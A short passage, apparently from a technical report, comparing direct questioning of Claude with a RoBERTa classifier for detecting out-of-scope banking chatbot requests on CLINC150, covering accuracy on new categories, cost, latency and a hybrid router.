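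Direct questioning has its clearest advantage when the list of services changes. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150 into two sets of 75 categories and trained RoBERTa on the first. RoBERTa's accuracy on queries from the second set was 0% because it could not output those categories. Claude, given only the new list, was 93.9% accurate. A bank that uses an outlier-trained detector and starts to sell mortgages would have to move its mortgage outliers into the supported set and retrain the detector.

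Cost is unlikely to decide the matter for a bank of this size, since checking 10,200 messages a day would cost about $2.55, but delay might. Claude took about 400 times as long as RoBERTa, and one in twenty of its queries took longer than 1.8 seconds. Rodrigues and Vas put the limit for a natural conversation at half a second. If the bank generates outliers for training instead, it uses a large model once to write near-scope requests, and a small classifier then checks each message in a few milliseconds. Zaera and colleagues' router is a compromise that uses the slower language model only for messages that a fast classifier is uncertain about.
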